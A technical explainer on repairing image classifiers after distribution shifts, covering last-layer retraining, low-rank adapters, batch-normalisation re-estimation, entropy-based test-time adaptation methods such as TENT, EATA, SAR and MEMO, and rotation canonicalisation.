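Sometimes a network has learned the right features, but its last layer gives too much weight to the wrong ones. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found this in a network trained on Waterbirds. The network was right on 73.8% of images in its worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, accuracy on its worst combination rose to 93.7%, nearly as good as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds, so the network could recognise the birds when the background didn't mislead it.

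Deep feature reweighting freezes everything except the last layer and fits a new one on held-out images, with equal numbers from each combination of bird and background, so the background no longer helps predict the bird. On a coloured version of MNIST, the network's features still encoded the digits' shapes even when its accuracy on the worst group was 0%. The method may not work if an easy feature always predicts the label during training, because the network may never learn the harder one.

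The balanced sample matters more than the new layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues found no improvement when the held-out images had the same imbalance as the training set, and large improvements when they were better balanced (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025). Collecting such a sample can take a lot of labelling. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 of 4,795 images, so someone drawing at random from similar data would have to label about 8,600 images to find 100 from that group. In tests on medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that last-layer retraining could help the worst groups but left the network susceptible to misleading clues (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

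Retraining only the last layer is also a poor choice when the old features don't suit the images. On photographs of house numbers, Davila and colleagues got 44.1% accuracy by retraining only the last layer of their ImageNet network and 95.6% by retraining all of it.

### Low-rank adapters

Another way to limit an update is to allow changes in many layers but restrict the form they take. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

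W_new = W + U V

If W is 768 by 768, as is typical in a mid-sized vision transformer, it has 589,824 weights. With rank 16, U is 768 by 16 and V is 16 by 768, so together they have 24,576 trainable weights, about 4% of the number in W. LoRA usually changes the query and value weights, according to *PVeRA* (2025). These belong to the attention step, which passes information between parts of the image. Since U V is added to W, the owner can remove the repair by subtracting U V.

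Other adapters insert small trainable modules between frozen blocks. *AdapterTune* (2026) compared modules after every block with modules after every second block. On CIFAR-10 with a small transformer, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points, so the exact placement may not matter much.

*Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) concluded that parameter-efficient methods reduce overfitting when labels are few. Davila and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they adapted LoRA to a convolutional network. LoRA beat full fine-tuning on the four datasets with the fewest training images (900 to 5,000) and lost on the five larger ones, but two of the four wins were by less than 0.2 points. The 2024 study also found adapters more robust to distribution shift than full fine-tuning, but averaging the fully tuned model's weights with the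 original ones, a method called WiSE, removed that advantage.

### Does the layer pattern hold in newer tests?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the block-by-block comparison on transformers, so the evidence is indirect. The closest support comes from Davila and colleagues, who used an evolutionary search to set a learning rate for each block of a convolutional network. The search favoured early blocks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and late blocks for flowers, aircraft, textures and skin lesions. They think this agrees with Lee and colleagues. But all nine tasks had new classes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a change in images from that of a change in labels. Their accuracy figures for the search are also optimistic, because they tested its five best configurations and reported the highest score.

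*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tracked the probability of the correct class through the layers of models retrained on blurred or noisy images. In the best models, this probability started out similar to the others' and was higher only in the middle-to-late layers. This shows where the class becomes easier to read, but a correction to early weights might first become visible there, so the result doesn't necessarily favour retraining later layers over early ones. The paper describes the finding as tentative. Similarly, in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a fully retrained transformer had its most useful features in the final layers even on images with speckle noise, but this doesn't show which layers needed retraining.

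Retraining only late layers is still risky for appearance shifts. The 2025 survey *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* warns that it can leave faults in the early features uncorrected. The pattern is a good guide to what to try first, but the AdamW results are a strong reason to test it on the model being repaired.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Label a random sample of images that arrived after the change. In *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025), success depended on how well the labelled images represented the target data. If the problem is a misleading background or colour, balance the training part of the sample across the combinations of class and clue.
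2. Divide the sample into images for training, images for choosing between repairs and images for the final test. Lee and colleagues used a further 100 labelled images to choose settings for Camelyon17, so the repair needed twice as many labels as the training set alone suggests.
3. List the candidates: no change, the first block, a middle block, the last few blocks, the last layer and all layers. For a transformer, add a low-rank adapter. Start with the part that the suspected shift points to.
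4. Train each candidate from the old weights with the same range of learning rates, perhaps three, and stop when accuracy on the choosing set no longer improves. If the labels have changed completely, include larger rates and a last layer that starts from random weights.
5. Compare candidates on the same images and count only those where exactly one of the two is right. If there are 12 such images, one candidate should win at least 10 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A 9–3 split or wider would occur about 15% of the time between equally good candidates.
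6. Repeat the leading candidates with two more random seeds. If they remain close, keep the one that changes the fewest weights. If there isn't time for so many runs, compare Auto-RGN with full fine-tuning and the last layer.
7. Measure the winner once on the final test images. Its score on the choosing set is likely to be too high, because it won partly by suiting those particular images.

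## Adapting to changed image appearance without labels

Most of that procedure is impossible when nobody has time to label images. Suppose the mail room's scanner glass gets dirty, and the owner has only the trained network and a growing collection of unlabeled, speckled digits. These can be enough to repair the network after an appearance shift, because what it has learned about each digit still applies. The simplest repair is to measure how far the dirt has shifted the network's activations and shift them back.

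### Measuring the normalisation statistics again

Batch normalisation rescales each value a in a channel (the values that one filter produces) to γ (a − μ) / σ + β. During training, the layer computes μ and σ over the current batch of images and keeps running averages of them. After training, it uses these stored averages for every image.

For example, if a channel has a source mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a stroke with an activation of 3 normalises to (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, ignoring γ and β. When the dirty glass turns every activation a into 0.5a + 3, the stroke's activation becomes 4.5. With the stored statistics, this normalises to (4.5 − 1) / 2 = 1.75, so later layers respond as if the stroke were much stronger than it is. The channel's mean on the dirty scans is 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.5, and its standard deviation is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With these new statistics, the stroke normalises to (4.5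 − 3.5) / 1 = 1, as before.

This works for any change of the form ca + d with positive c:

(ca + d − (cμ + d)) / (cσ) = (a − μ) / σ

Real image damage is rarely that uniform. If speckles randomly raise some activations in a channel and lower others, new normalization statistics restore the channel's average and spread but don't remove the random changes.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested the repair on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). When they computed the batch normalization statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity, a standard 50-layer residual network's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed the same repair at about the same time.

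An owner may not want to wait for 50,000 images. Statistics from a handful are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones:

μ_mix = N / (N + n) × μ_source + n / (N + n) × μ_target

Here n is the number of target images, and the source statistics are weighted as if they came from N images. The variance σ² follows the same formula. With batches of eight images, mixing gave 48.6% accuracy, most of the full gain. Without source statistics, the repair needed batches of about eight images before it outperformed the unrepaired classifier, and the improvement levelled off after 16 to 32 images. The suggested N is between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

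The images in a batch also need to share the same kind of corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation lowered the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A single mean and standard deviation can't correct several different changes, so a mail room with one clean scanner and one dirty one should probably keep separate statistics for each.

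The benefit also disappeared for two networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, and new statistics made the larger network's results slightly worse. Their pretraining may have already included enough poor-quality photographs for them to handle the corruptions.

### Why a batch of one class breaks the repair

Normalising with new statistics removes whatever the images in a batch have in common, which can include their class. Suppose the channel above responds to closed loops, giving 3 for digits with a loop and −1 for digits without one, and the two kinds are equally common. The mean is then 1 and the standard deviation 2, as before, so digits with a loop normalise to +1 and those without to −1.

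Now suppose a clean batch contains only 0s. If half of them give an activation of 2.9 and half give 3.1, the new mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the activations normalise to −1 and +1. Later layers then process half of the 0s as digits without a loop because of a meaningless difference of 0.2. The repair has caused errors on images that the classifier handled correctly before.

Mixing in the source statistics helps. If source and target count equally, the mean is 2 and the variance about 2, so the 0s normalise to roughly 0.7, much closer to the correct value of 1. But it also weakens the correction when the scanner is dirty. With a normal mix of digits, the stroke that should normalise to 1 would come out at 1.42, about halfway between the damaged value and the correct one. An owner who knows that similar images arrive together can avoid this trade-off by shuffling them or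 computing the statistics over a longer stretch of the stream.

### TENT

New statistics leave the weights γ and β at their old values. TENT adjusts these as well, to make the network more confident. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measure confidence by entropy. For a batch of B images, the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c | x_i) log p(c | x_i)

An image that the network splits evenly between 1 and 7 contributes 0.69. One that it calls a 7 with 99% probability contributes 0.06. The method goes like this:

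1. Discard the stored μ and σ in every normalisation layer. Freeze all weights except γ and β.
2. When a batch arrives, compute μ and σ from it layer by layer, and output the predictions.
3. Compute L and its gradients, and take one small step: γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ, and likewise for β, where η is the learning rate.
4. Use the new γ and β for the next batch.

The predictions in step 2 come before the update, so each batch benefits only from updates on earlier batches. Limiting the update to γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the weights in these networks, matters a good deal. When Wang and colleagues let TENT change every weight, it never did better than the unadapted network. Changing only the last layer could raise accuracy at first, but accuracy then fell as training went on.

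On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted network classified 59.2% of images correctly. New statistics alone raised accuracy to 82.7%, and TENT raised it to 85.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new statistics, which require no training.

TENT helped more on digits. A network trained on photographs of house numbers classified 81.8% of MNIST digits correctly without adaptation and 84.3% with new normalization statistics. With TENT, it reached 87.5% when it classified the digits as they arrived, and 90.0% when it adapted in one pass over the digits and classified them in a second. In the reverse direction, TENT lowered the accuracy of a network trained on MNIST from 28.7% to 20.2% on the house numbers.

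### How confident errors reinforce themselves

The reason for such failures is easiest to see with two classes. Let s be the score for 7 minus the score for 1, so the probability of a 7 is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The derivative of the entropy is

dH/ds = −s p (1 − p)

A step that lowers the entropy therefore raises s if s is positive and lowers it if s is negative, regardless of the true label. The push on s is zero at p = 50%, strongest at about 82%, and fades as p approaches 100%. A sloppy 1 that the network classifies as a 7 with 82% probability therefore gets the strongest possible push in the wrong direction.

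All images share the same γ and β, so the push towards 7 affects other images too. The network's predicted probability that another sloppy 1 is a 7 may rise from 45% to 55%, and from then on that image also pushes towards 7. Maharana and colleagues warn about this error accumulation. Nothing in the loss prevents it, because a network that classifies every image as a 7 with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

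Wang and colleagues point out that adapting to a single image has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. They try to prevent this by sharing weights across a batch of images, which makes the trivial solution harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

Entropy is a good sign of accuracy when the model hasn't been adapted to optimise it. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* reports a correlation of −0.93 between a batch's average entropy and its accuracy. After adaptation, the link can be much weaker. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the same entropy-based method five times on blurred ImageNet images, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were nearly identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but the accuracies ranged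 from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so an owner can't rely on a model's confidence to pick a good run.

### What EATA, SAR and CoTTA add

EATA (2022) tries to keep bad examples out of the update. It starts from the finding, which *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) also reports, that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt. The network is often wrong about these, so sharpening its answers is often a step in the wrong direction. EATA skips any image whose entropy exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.4 × log C for C classes. It also skips images whose predictions resemble those it has already learned from, which saves computation and keeps a run of similar images from dominating. Finally, it adds a penalty against forgetting:

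λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i,source)²

where θ_i are the weights under adjustment and F_i estimates how much the network's behaviour on source images depends on each of them. Weights that matter a lot for clean digits can then move only a little.

With ten digits, the filter removes images whose prediction entropy is above 0.92. A prediction with 80% on one digit and the rest spread evenly over the other nine is just above this threshold. A prediction split evenly between 1 and 7 has an entropy of only 0.69, so that image passes. The filter therefore removes images whose predictions are spread over many classes, but it keeps those misclassified with high confidence, such as a 1 classified as a 7.

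SAR (2023) deals with sudden collapse, which is a particular danger when batches are small or contain mostly one class. Such batches give noisy gradients, and one bad step can change a great many predictions. SAR keeps EATA's entropy filter and then looks for weights where the entropy stays low even if they shift slightly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), it solves a minimax problem, which one can write as

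minimise over θ the maximum of H(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ limits the size of the shift. It also watches the loss on each batch. If the entropy drops to almost nothing, which is what happens when a network gives every image the same confident answer, SAR restores earlier weights.

CoTTA is designed for streams that keep changing. It keeps a second copy of the network, called the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's weights. The teacher labels several altered versions of each image, and the first network is trained on the average of those predictions. One bad update hardly changes the teacher, so errors are less likely to compound. To limit forgetting, CoTTA also resets a random subset of weights to their source values at every step. If each weight had a 1% chance of being reset at each step, about 63% of them would be reset at least once in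 100 steps. The second copy uses extra memory, and labelling several versions of each image takes extra time.

### MEMO and the choice of layers

When images arrive one by one, MEMO makes several altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its contrast. It averages the network's predictions on these copies and adjusts the weights to lower the entropy of that average.

Averaging first matters when the copies get different predictions. Suppose the network is certain that one copy shows a 1 and that another shows a 7. Each prediction has an entropy of zero, so TENT's loss is already at its minimum. The average is split 50–50 and has an entropy of 0.69, so MEMO pushes the network to give both copies the same answer. This uses the outside assumption that cropping a digit doesn't change what it is. MEMO depends on that assumption being right, and the network may still settle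 on the wrong digit for every copy.

After adapting to each image, the owner can either reset the weights or keep the changes. Lee and colleagues tested both options while letting MEMO adjust different parts of the network. In the table, "block" means the first block on ImageNet-C and the first two on CIFAR-10-C.

| Part adjusted | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
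|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All layers | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Block | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

When the network is reset after each image, adjusting all layers works best, but the improvement is limited because the network adapts to only one image at a time. Keeping the changes lets small improvements add up, and on CIFAR-10-C this gains more than seven points if only the early layers are adjusted. On ImageNet-C, keeping changes to all layers reduced accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 46.5% for the unadapted network and 49.0% for adjusting only the first block. Freezing the later layers seems to limit how far errors can spread. Lee and colleagues similarly found that, with labels, adjusting early layers worked best on corrupted images.

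On ImageNet-C, though, the first block gained only 2.5 points, and the first layer alone gained nothing. Resets would be safer for an owner who can't watch the results closely, because they never did worse than no adaptation in this test.

### Where adaptation helps and where it does harm

Average scores can hide the conditions in which a repair does damage. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, therefore scored every combination of 15 corruptions and five severities in CIFAR-10-C separately. They used a wide residual network trained on clean images and compared new statistics, TENT and their own version of EATA. Each of the 75 conditions had 10,000 images in batches of 200, and each method started afresh in every condition. These are the average accuracies:

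| Severity | No repair | New statistics | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Over all conditions, new statistics gained 12.2 points, EATA 12.3 and TENT 13.3. At the highest severity, TENT gained 24.9 points, but new statistics alone gained 23.1. The gains were largest for noise (26 to 28 points) and smallest for weather effects such as fog and snow (about 5).

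Each method also did worse than no repair in some conditions: six for TENT and seven for each of the others. Nearly all were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small. Under the mildest brightness change, TENT lost 1.1 points and new statistics lost 0.8. A likely reason is that statistics from 200 images are less accurate than the stored ones from the whole training set, so replacing them lowers accuracy slightly when there is nothing to correct. TENT then adds an unnecessary update.

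The hardest condition was severe impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The unadapted network scored 27.1%, about as low as the MNIST network on house numbers, but TENT raised the score to 67.0%. Updating the normalisation statistics alone gave 63.7%, so most predictions were already right when TENT sharpened them. TENT's success probably depends on the network's accuracy after renormalisation, so it can still help when the initial score is low.

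Larger batches gave better statistics but didn't always make TENT more accurate. Its average accuracy over six corruptions rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 to 85.1% with batches of 128, then fell to 84.8% with batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that the drop may be due to fewer updates, since ten thousand images allow about 313 updates in batches of 32 but only 20 in batches of 512. They didn't test this by varying the number of updates separately. They saw no collapse when they ran a stream of 256 batches without resets.

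The EATA results probably reflect a filtering threshold that doesn't suit ten classes, so they are little evidence of how well EATA can work. EATA differed from plain new statistics by an average of only 0.09 points, and Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filtering had left it almost inactive. Their settings make this very likely. They discard an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the running average of earlier predictions exceeds 0.05. When that average covers ten classes evenly, even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, and less confident predictions have higher similarities, so the filter would reject every image. With 1,000 classes, a completely confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.03 and would pass.

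The study also covers only one network and one dataset, and leaves out SAR and CoTTA. It doesn't test batches dominated by one class, where new statistics should do the most harm. TENT had the best average at every severity, but its confidence interval overlaps widely with those of the other two methods. Much of the intervals' width comes from differences between corruptions, so comparing the methods condition by condition would have been more informative.

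### Cleaning the image before the classifier reads it

All these methods change something inside the network. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (Danda, Challa and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the classifier frozen and trains a second network, with 6.2 million weights, to clean the images before they reach the classifier. Because there are no pairs of dirty and clean images to learn from, this second network is trained to make the classifier's features on target images follow the same distribution as its stored features on source images.

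To compare the distributions, they use this function of a point z:

U(z) = average over data points X of (z − X) / ‖z − X‖

In one dimension, each term is +1 if X lies below z and −1 if it lies above, so U(z) is the share of points below z minus the share above, which is zero at the median. With hundreds of features, U(z) is a vector that describes where z lies relative to all the points. The loss is the squared difference between U(z) computed from source features and U(z) computed from cleaned target features, averaged over reference points z. These reference points are source features that the classifier classified with high confidence, in equal numbers per class.

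The two distributions can match even when the classes don't. Danda and colleagues give the example of two interlocking half-moons, one per class. A half-turn maps each moon onto the other, so the overall distribution fits perfectly but every label is wrong. They initialize the cleaner to return its input unchanged, hoping that the nearest solution is the right one. This is reasonable if the classifier still gets a fair number of corrupted images right. A change in class frequencies would probably cause trouble too. If the dirty scans contain more 1s than the source data did, an exact match would require making some of the 1s look like other digits.

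The table gives accuracies at the highest severity for a convolutional network and three small transformers.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10-C, before | CIFAR-10-C, after | CIFAR-100-C, before | CIFAR-100-C, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 54.4% | 79.4% | 38.7% | 49.9% |
| CCT | 80.3% | 88.8% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| CVT | 54.6% | 70.3% | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| ViT-Lite | 53.2% | 69.0% | 39.2% | 43.1% |

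On TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, the gains were only 3 to 5 points. On ResNet18, the cleaner also scored lower than SoTTA, a method for networks with batch normalisation that has published scores of 82.2% and 60.5%. Danda and colleagues stress that their best result, 88.8% with CCT, beats SoTTA. But CCT scored 80.3% before any repair, so most of that lead comes from the better classifier. The cleaner's main advantage is that it works with any architecture. However, it needs stored source features, which an owner who bought the classifier may not have, and in one typical setup it raised peak memory during training from 765 to 1,429 MB.

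### Transformers and CLIP

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation within each image. These layers store no statistics that could go out of date when the scanner gets dirty, and they still work when a batch contains only 0s. But the simplest repair, replacing stored statistics, is unavailable, which can be a disadvantage. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, a residual network with group normalisation, which also works within each image, handled corruption slightly better than one with batch normalisation. After getting new statistics, the network with batch normalisation did much better than the one with group normalisation.

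Entropy-based methods can still adjust layer normalisation's weights, γ and β. Because their five runs differed widely, Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of these weights at once and average the predictions. They give each copy different training settings and add a penalty that discourages the copies from responding to the same image features. They report gains of 3 to 4 points on ImageNet-C when the corruptions are mixed, 2 to 3 when images arrive singly, and 1 to 2.5 when class frequencies shift. Keeping several copies alone added 2.2 points for a transformer that received single images, so much of the benefit may come from averaging.

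CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, which gives a repair more places to act. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares more than 20 methods on a mid-sized vision transformer. Some of its results on ImageNet-C are:

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 25.5% |
| TPT | Part of the text, using altered copies of the image | 25.6% |
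| TENT | Normalisation weights | 26.9% |
| OnZeta | A running estimate of the class frequencies | 29.4% |
| BATCLIP | Weights in both the image and the text networks | 30.9% |
| SAR | Normalisation weights, with filtering | 31.6% |
| DeYO | Normalisation weights, with evidence from image patches | 35.0% |

TENT gains only 1.4 points here. That would make sense if most of its gain on CIFAR-10-C came from the new statistics, which a transformer with layer normalisation can't use. SAR and DeYO adjust the same kind of weights and do much better, so the choice of images to learn from seems to matter more than the number of weights. CLIP scores 66.7% on clean ImageNet, so even DeYO recovers less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the corruptions.

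TPT's ranking is a little surprising, because it applies MEMO's idea to CLIP's text. It adjusts the text to lower the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of an image, after discarding the copies with the least confident predictions. Changing the text can't do much about noise that has already distorted the image features, which may be why TPT gains nothing on corruptions. TPT resets after every image, and without these resets its accuracy in the benchmark eventually fell to about 3%.

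Methods that use gradients are also slower and need more memory. TPT takes 0.35 seconds per image and BATCLIP takes 0.57, while most methods without gradients take 0.10 to 0.15. Peak memory rises from 0.75 GiB for plain CLIP to 3.8 GiB for TPT and 8.5 GiB for BATCLIP. OnZeta uses no gradients, needs 1.3 GiB and still beats TENT on corrupted images, so it is a sensible first choice on a small device.

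## Correcting for rotated and flipped images

Rotating an image mostly moves its pixels to new places, whereas noise and blur destroy part of it. If the owner knows the angle, they can rotate each image back before passing it to the frozen classifier. In MNIST-flip, reversing the list of 784 pixels restores each upside-down digit exactly. The small convolutional network should then score about 99% again, without retraining or labels. A patch on the same network averaged 94.5% and needed thousands of labelled digits.

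Rotating an image by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees loses a little detail, because it cuts off the corners and forces the software to estimate new pixel values. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, measured this loss on ImageNet. A 50-layer residual network scored 73.3% on upright photographs and 49.0% when they rotated each photograph to one of eight angles, 45 degrees apart. Rotating the photographs back by the known angle raised accuracy to 70.8%.

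Mirroring needs its own correction because rotation can't undo it, except when an image is mirrored both horizontally and vertically, as in MNIST-flip.

If a technician remounts the camera without noting the angle, all the images share one angle, and the owner has to find it only once. With 100 labelled digits, the owner can try 24 angles, 15 degrees apart, and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy. Without labels, they can pick the angle at which the images look most typical on average. A single 6 might be an upside-down 9, but the owner can work out the angle from the 2s, 4s and 7s in the same batch.

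### Estimating the angle of each image

Most research deals with the harder case in which every image has its own angle. Canonicalisation estimates the angle of each image, turns the image to a standard position and passes it to the classifier. Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, write the result as

prediction = f(h(x)⁻¹ x)

where f is the classifier, h(x) is the estimated turn and h(x)⁻¹ undoes it. The estimate has to follow the image: if x turns by another 30 degrees, h(x) must grow by 30 degrees. Then every turned copy of a digit ends up in the same position, and f gives them all the same answer.

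Kaba and colleagues describe two ways to get such an estimate. One is a small network whose design guarantees that its output turns with its input. The other gives each candidate position a score E, called an energy, and picks the lowest:

h(x) = the turn g that minimises E(g⁻¹ x)

The second way works with any scoring network. Suppose the candidates are eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. The search scores the same eight pictures whichever of these rotations an image arrives in, so it finds the same lowest-scoring picture, apart from ties and small resampling differences.

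Giving the same answer for every angle doesn't make the answer right, though. If h turns every digit upside down, it meets the definition perfectly and the frozen classifier still fails. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, found a milder version of this. When they trained the angle estimator only to help classification, it left CIFAR-10 images at angles spread all the way round the circle. They fixed it by adding a loss on ordinary upright images,

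L_prior = −log p(no turn | x)

which rewards the estimator for leaving them alone. The estimator's design carries this lesson over to the other angles.

On CIFAR-10, a residual network averaged 57.8% accuracy over eight rotation angles, and the method raised this to 95.3%. Accuracy on upright images fell from 97.0% to 96.2%. However, the method also included retraining the classifier, and retraining on rotated copies without any estimator gave 94.4% over the eight angles.

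Their tests on segmentation, or outlining objects, are closer to a true repair because they froze the main model and trained only the estimator. They used the upright-image loss, which needs no class labels. For Mask R-CNN, a standard segmentation network, the average score over four right-angle positions rose from 27.7 to 44.5, while the upright score fell from 45.6 to 44.5. A smaller estimator, with 0.2 million weights instead of 1.9 million, reached only 35.8 on both measures. For the much larger Segment Anything Model, the estimator added 0.3% to the number of weights and 7.3% to the running time, so canonicalisation can add very little overhead when the main model is big.

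The orientation estimator doesn't need a special design. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) passes an image's rotated copies through an ordinary network in parallel and compares each output with a reference vector to choose an orientation. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) uses the task network to guide the choice. This is an option if the owner can still train the network, but it is less useful if the network is frozen.

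### Searching for a typical view

Singhal and colleagues avoid training an estimator by using CLIP to judge which position looks most typical. They turn a photograph to eight angles, and for each copy compute

E = mean class score − 0.5 × highest class score

A low value means that one class fits the picture much better than the average class does. The copy with the lowest value goes to the classifier. The results on ImageNet were:

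| Classifier | Turned, no repair | Turned, CLIP search | Turned, angle known | Upright, no repair | Upright, CLIP search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 49.0% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
| Vision transformer | 58.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% |
| CLIP | 67.0% | 73.9% | 75.3% | 77.1% | 75.2% |

The search recovers over half of the lost accuracy in each case, but it also turns some photographs that were already upright. For the residual network, accuracy rises by 13.4 points on turned images and falls by 8.9 on upright ones, so running the search on every image raises overall accuracy only if at least 40% of them are turned. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%.

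The search takes about eight times as much computation as one pass through CLIP. That is a lot to add to a small digit classifier, and what CLIP has learned about typical photographs may not help much with handwriting.

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, store the classifier's features for source images and score each candidate version of a test image by its distance to the nearest stored features. If a digit has also been stretched or slanted, there are too many combinations to try, so they sample some at random and refine the best with a few gradient steps. They limit the search to 60 evaluations, counting a pass through the network as one and a pass that also computes gradients as two.

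The success of a search for the right rotation depends heavily on the score used to compare angles. On a test with ImageNet objects rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds, a search over 17 angles using feature distances raised a residual network's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. A search using the classifier's output scores reached only 48.3%. Averaging the predictions over 16 rotated copies, without choosing one, gave 54.9%.

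On MNIST digits with random rotation, slant and scale, the distance-based search reached 89.8% accuracy. It scored 95.1% on unaltered digits, well below the unrepaired network, because the search altered those too. Storing the features raised memory for the model and its data from 19 to 230 MB.

Lindner and colleagues therefore run the search only when the distance score S(x) exceeds a threshold, and keep the result only when it lowers the score. On their datasets, this preserved most of the accuracy on unaltered images but lost part of the gain on altered ones. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar check, comparing an image's score with those of copies rotated a quarter turn each way, and distinguished upright photographs from turned ones 95% of the time.

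An owner who still has labelled source images can get better results. Lindner and colleagues made altered copies of these images and trained a separate network to predict whether the frozen classifier would label each copy correctly. Using that prediction as the search score gave 98.1% accuracy on altered MNIST digits and 98.6% on unaltered ones.

Another method tested on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten letters and digits, used a gate to switch between the original classifier and a second one trained on altered images. It beat the gated search with a trained score. If training a second classifier is feasible, it is probably better than an elaborate search.

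### Networks built to handle rotation

Rotation-equivariant networks handle rotation inside the classifier. A simple version applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn rearranges the filter responses without losing any, so taking the largest response over all positions and orientations gives the same value. The responses are called "equivariant" because they change in step with the image, and the final answer is called "invariant" because it doesn't change.

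Equivariant networks work well on altered images. On EMNIST, Lindner and colleagues got 83.9% accuracy on altered characters with one, compared with 56.1% for their distance-based search on an ordinary network. But the owner normally has to choose this design before deployment and train the network from scratch. An ordinary network is hard to convert because its filters were trained for one orientation and its later layers depend on the filters' responses in that form. Equivariance also covers only the changes the designer allowed for, so a network built for quarter-turns has no guarantee at 45 degrees.

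### Rotation prediction as a training signal

Test-time training, which adjusts a network during use by having it predict rotations, also requires preparation before deployment. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang et al., 2020) introduced a version that trains the network from the start with two branches on shared early layers, one to predict the image's class and the other to predict whether it has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

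Whether this helps with the class depends on how the two tasks interact. For a small step of size η on the shared weights,

change in class loss ≈ −η × (gradient of class loss · gradient of rotation loss)

so the step helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This is plausible for a speckled 7, since recognising its strokes helps with both tasks.

When a 7 arrives upside down, the program labels the image "0 degrees", but the network has learned to label such an image "180 degrees". The update therefore trains the shared layers to treat upside-down strokes as upright. This does not necessarily make the digit easier to recognise, and it may damage features that the classifier relies on. If the digit arrives rotated by 45 degrees, none of the four copies matches an orientation from training.

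For rotated or flipped images, it makes more sense to use the side branch without updating anything. If the branch predicts a rotation of 180 degrees, the owner can turn the image back by that amount, using the branch as a simple canonicaliser. It would still be unreliable for symmetrical digits such as 0, 1 and 8.

### Following a slow turn

If a camera mount slips by a degree or two each week, the classifier can label each week's images with its own predictions and retrain on them. This method is called gradual self-training. Kumar, Ma and Liang tested it on digits in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020).

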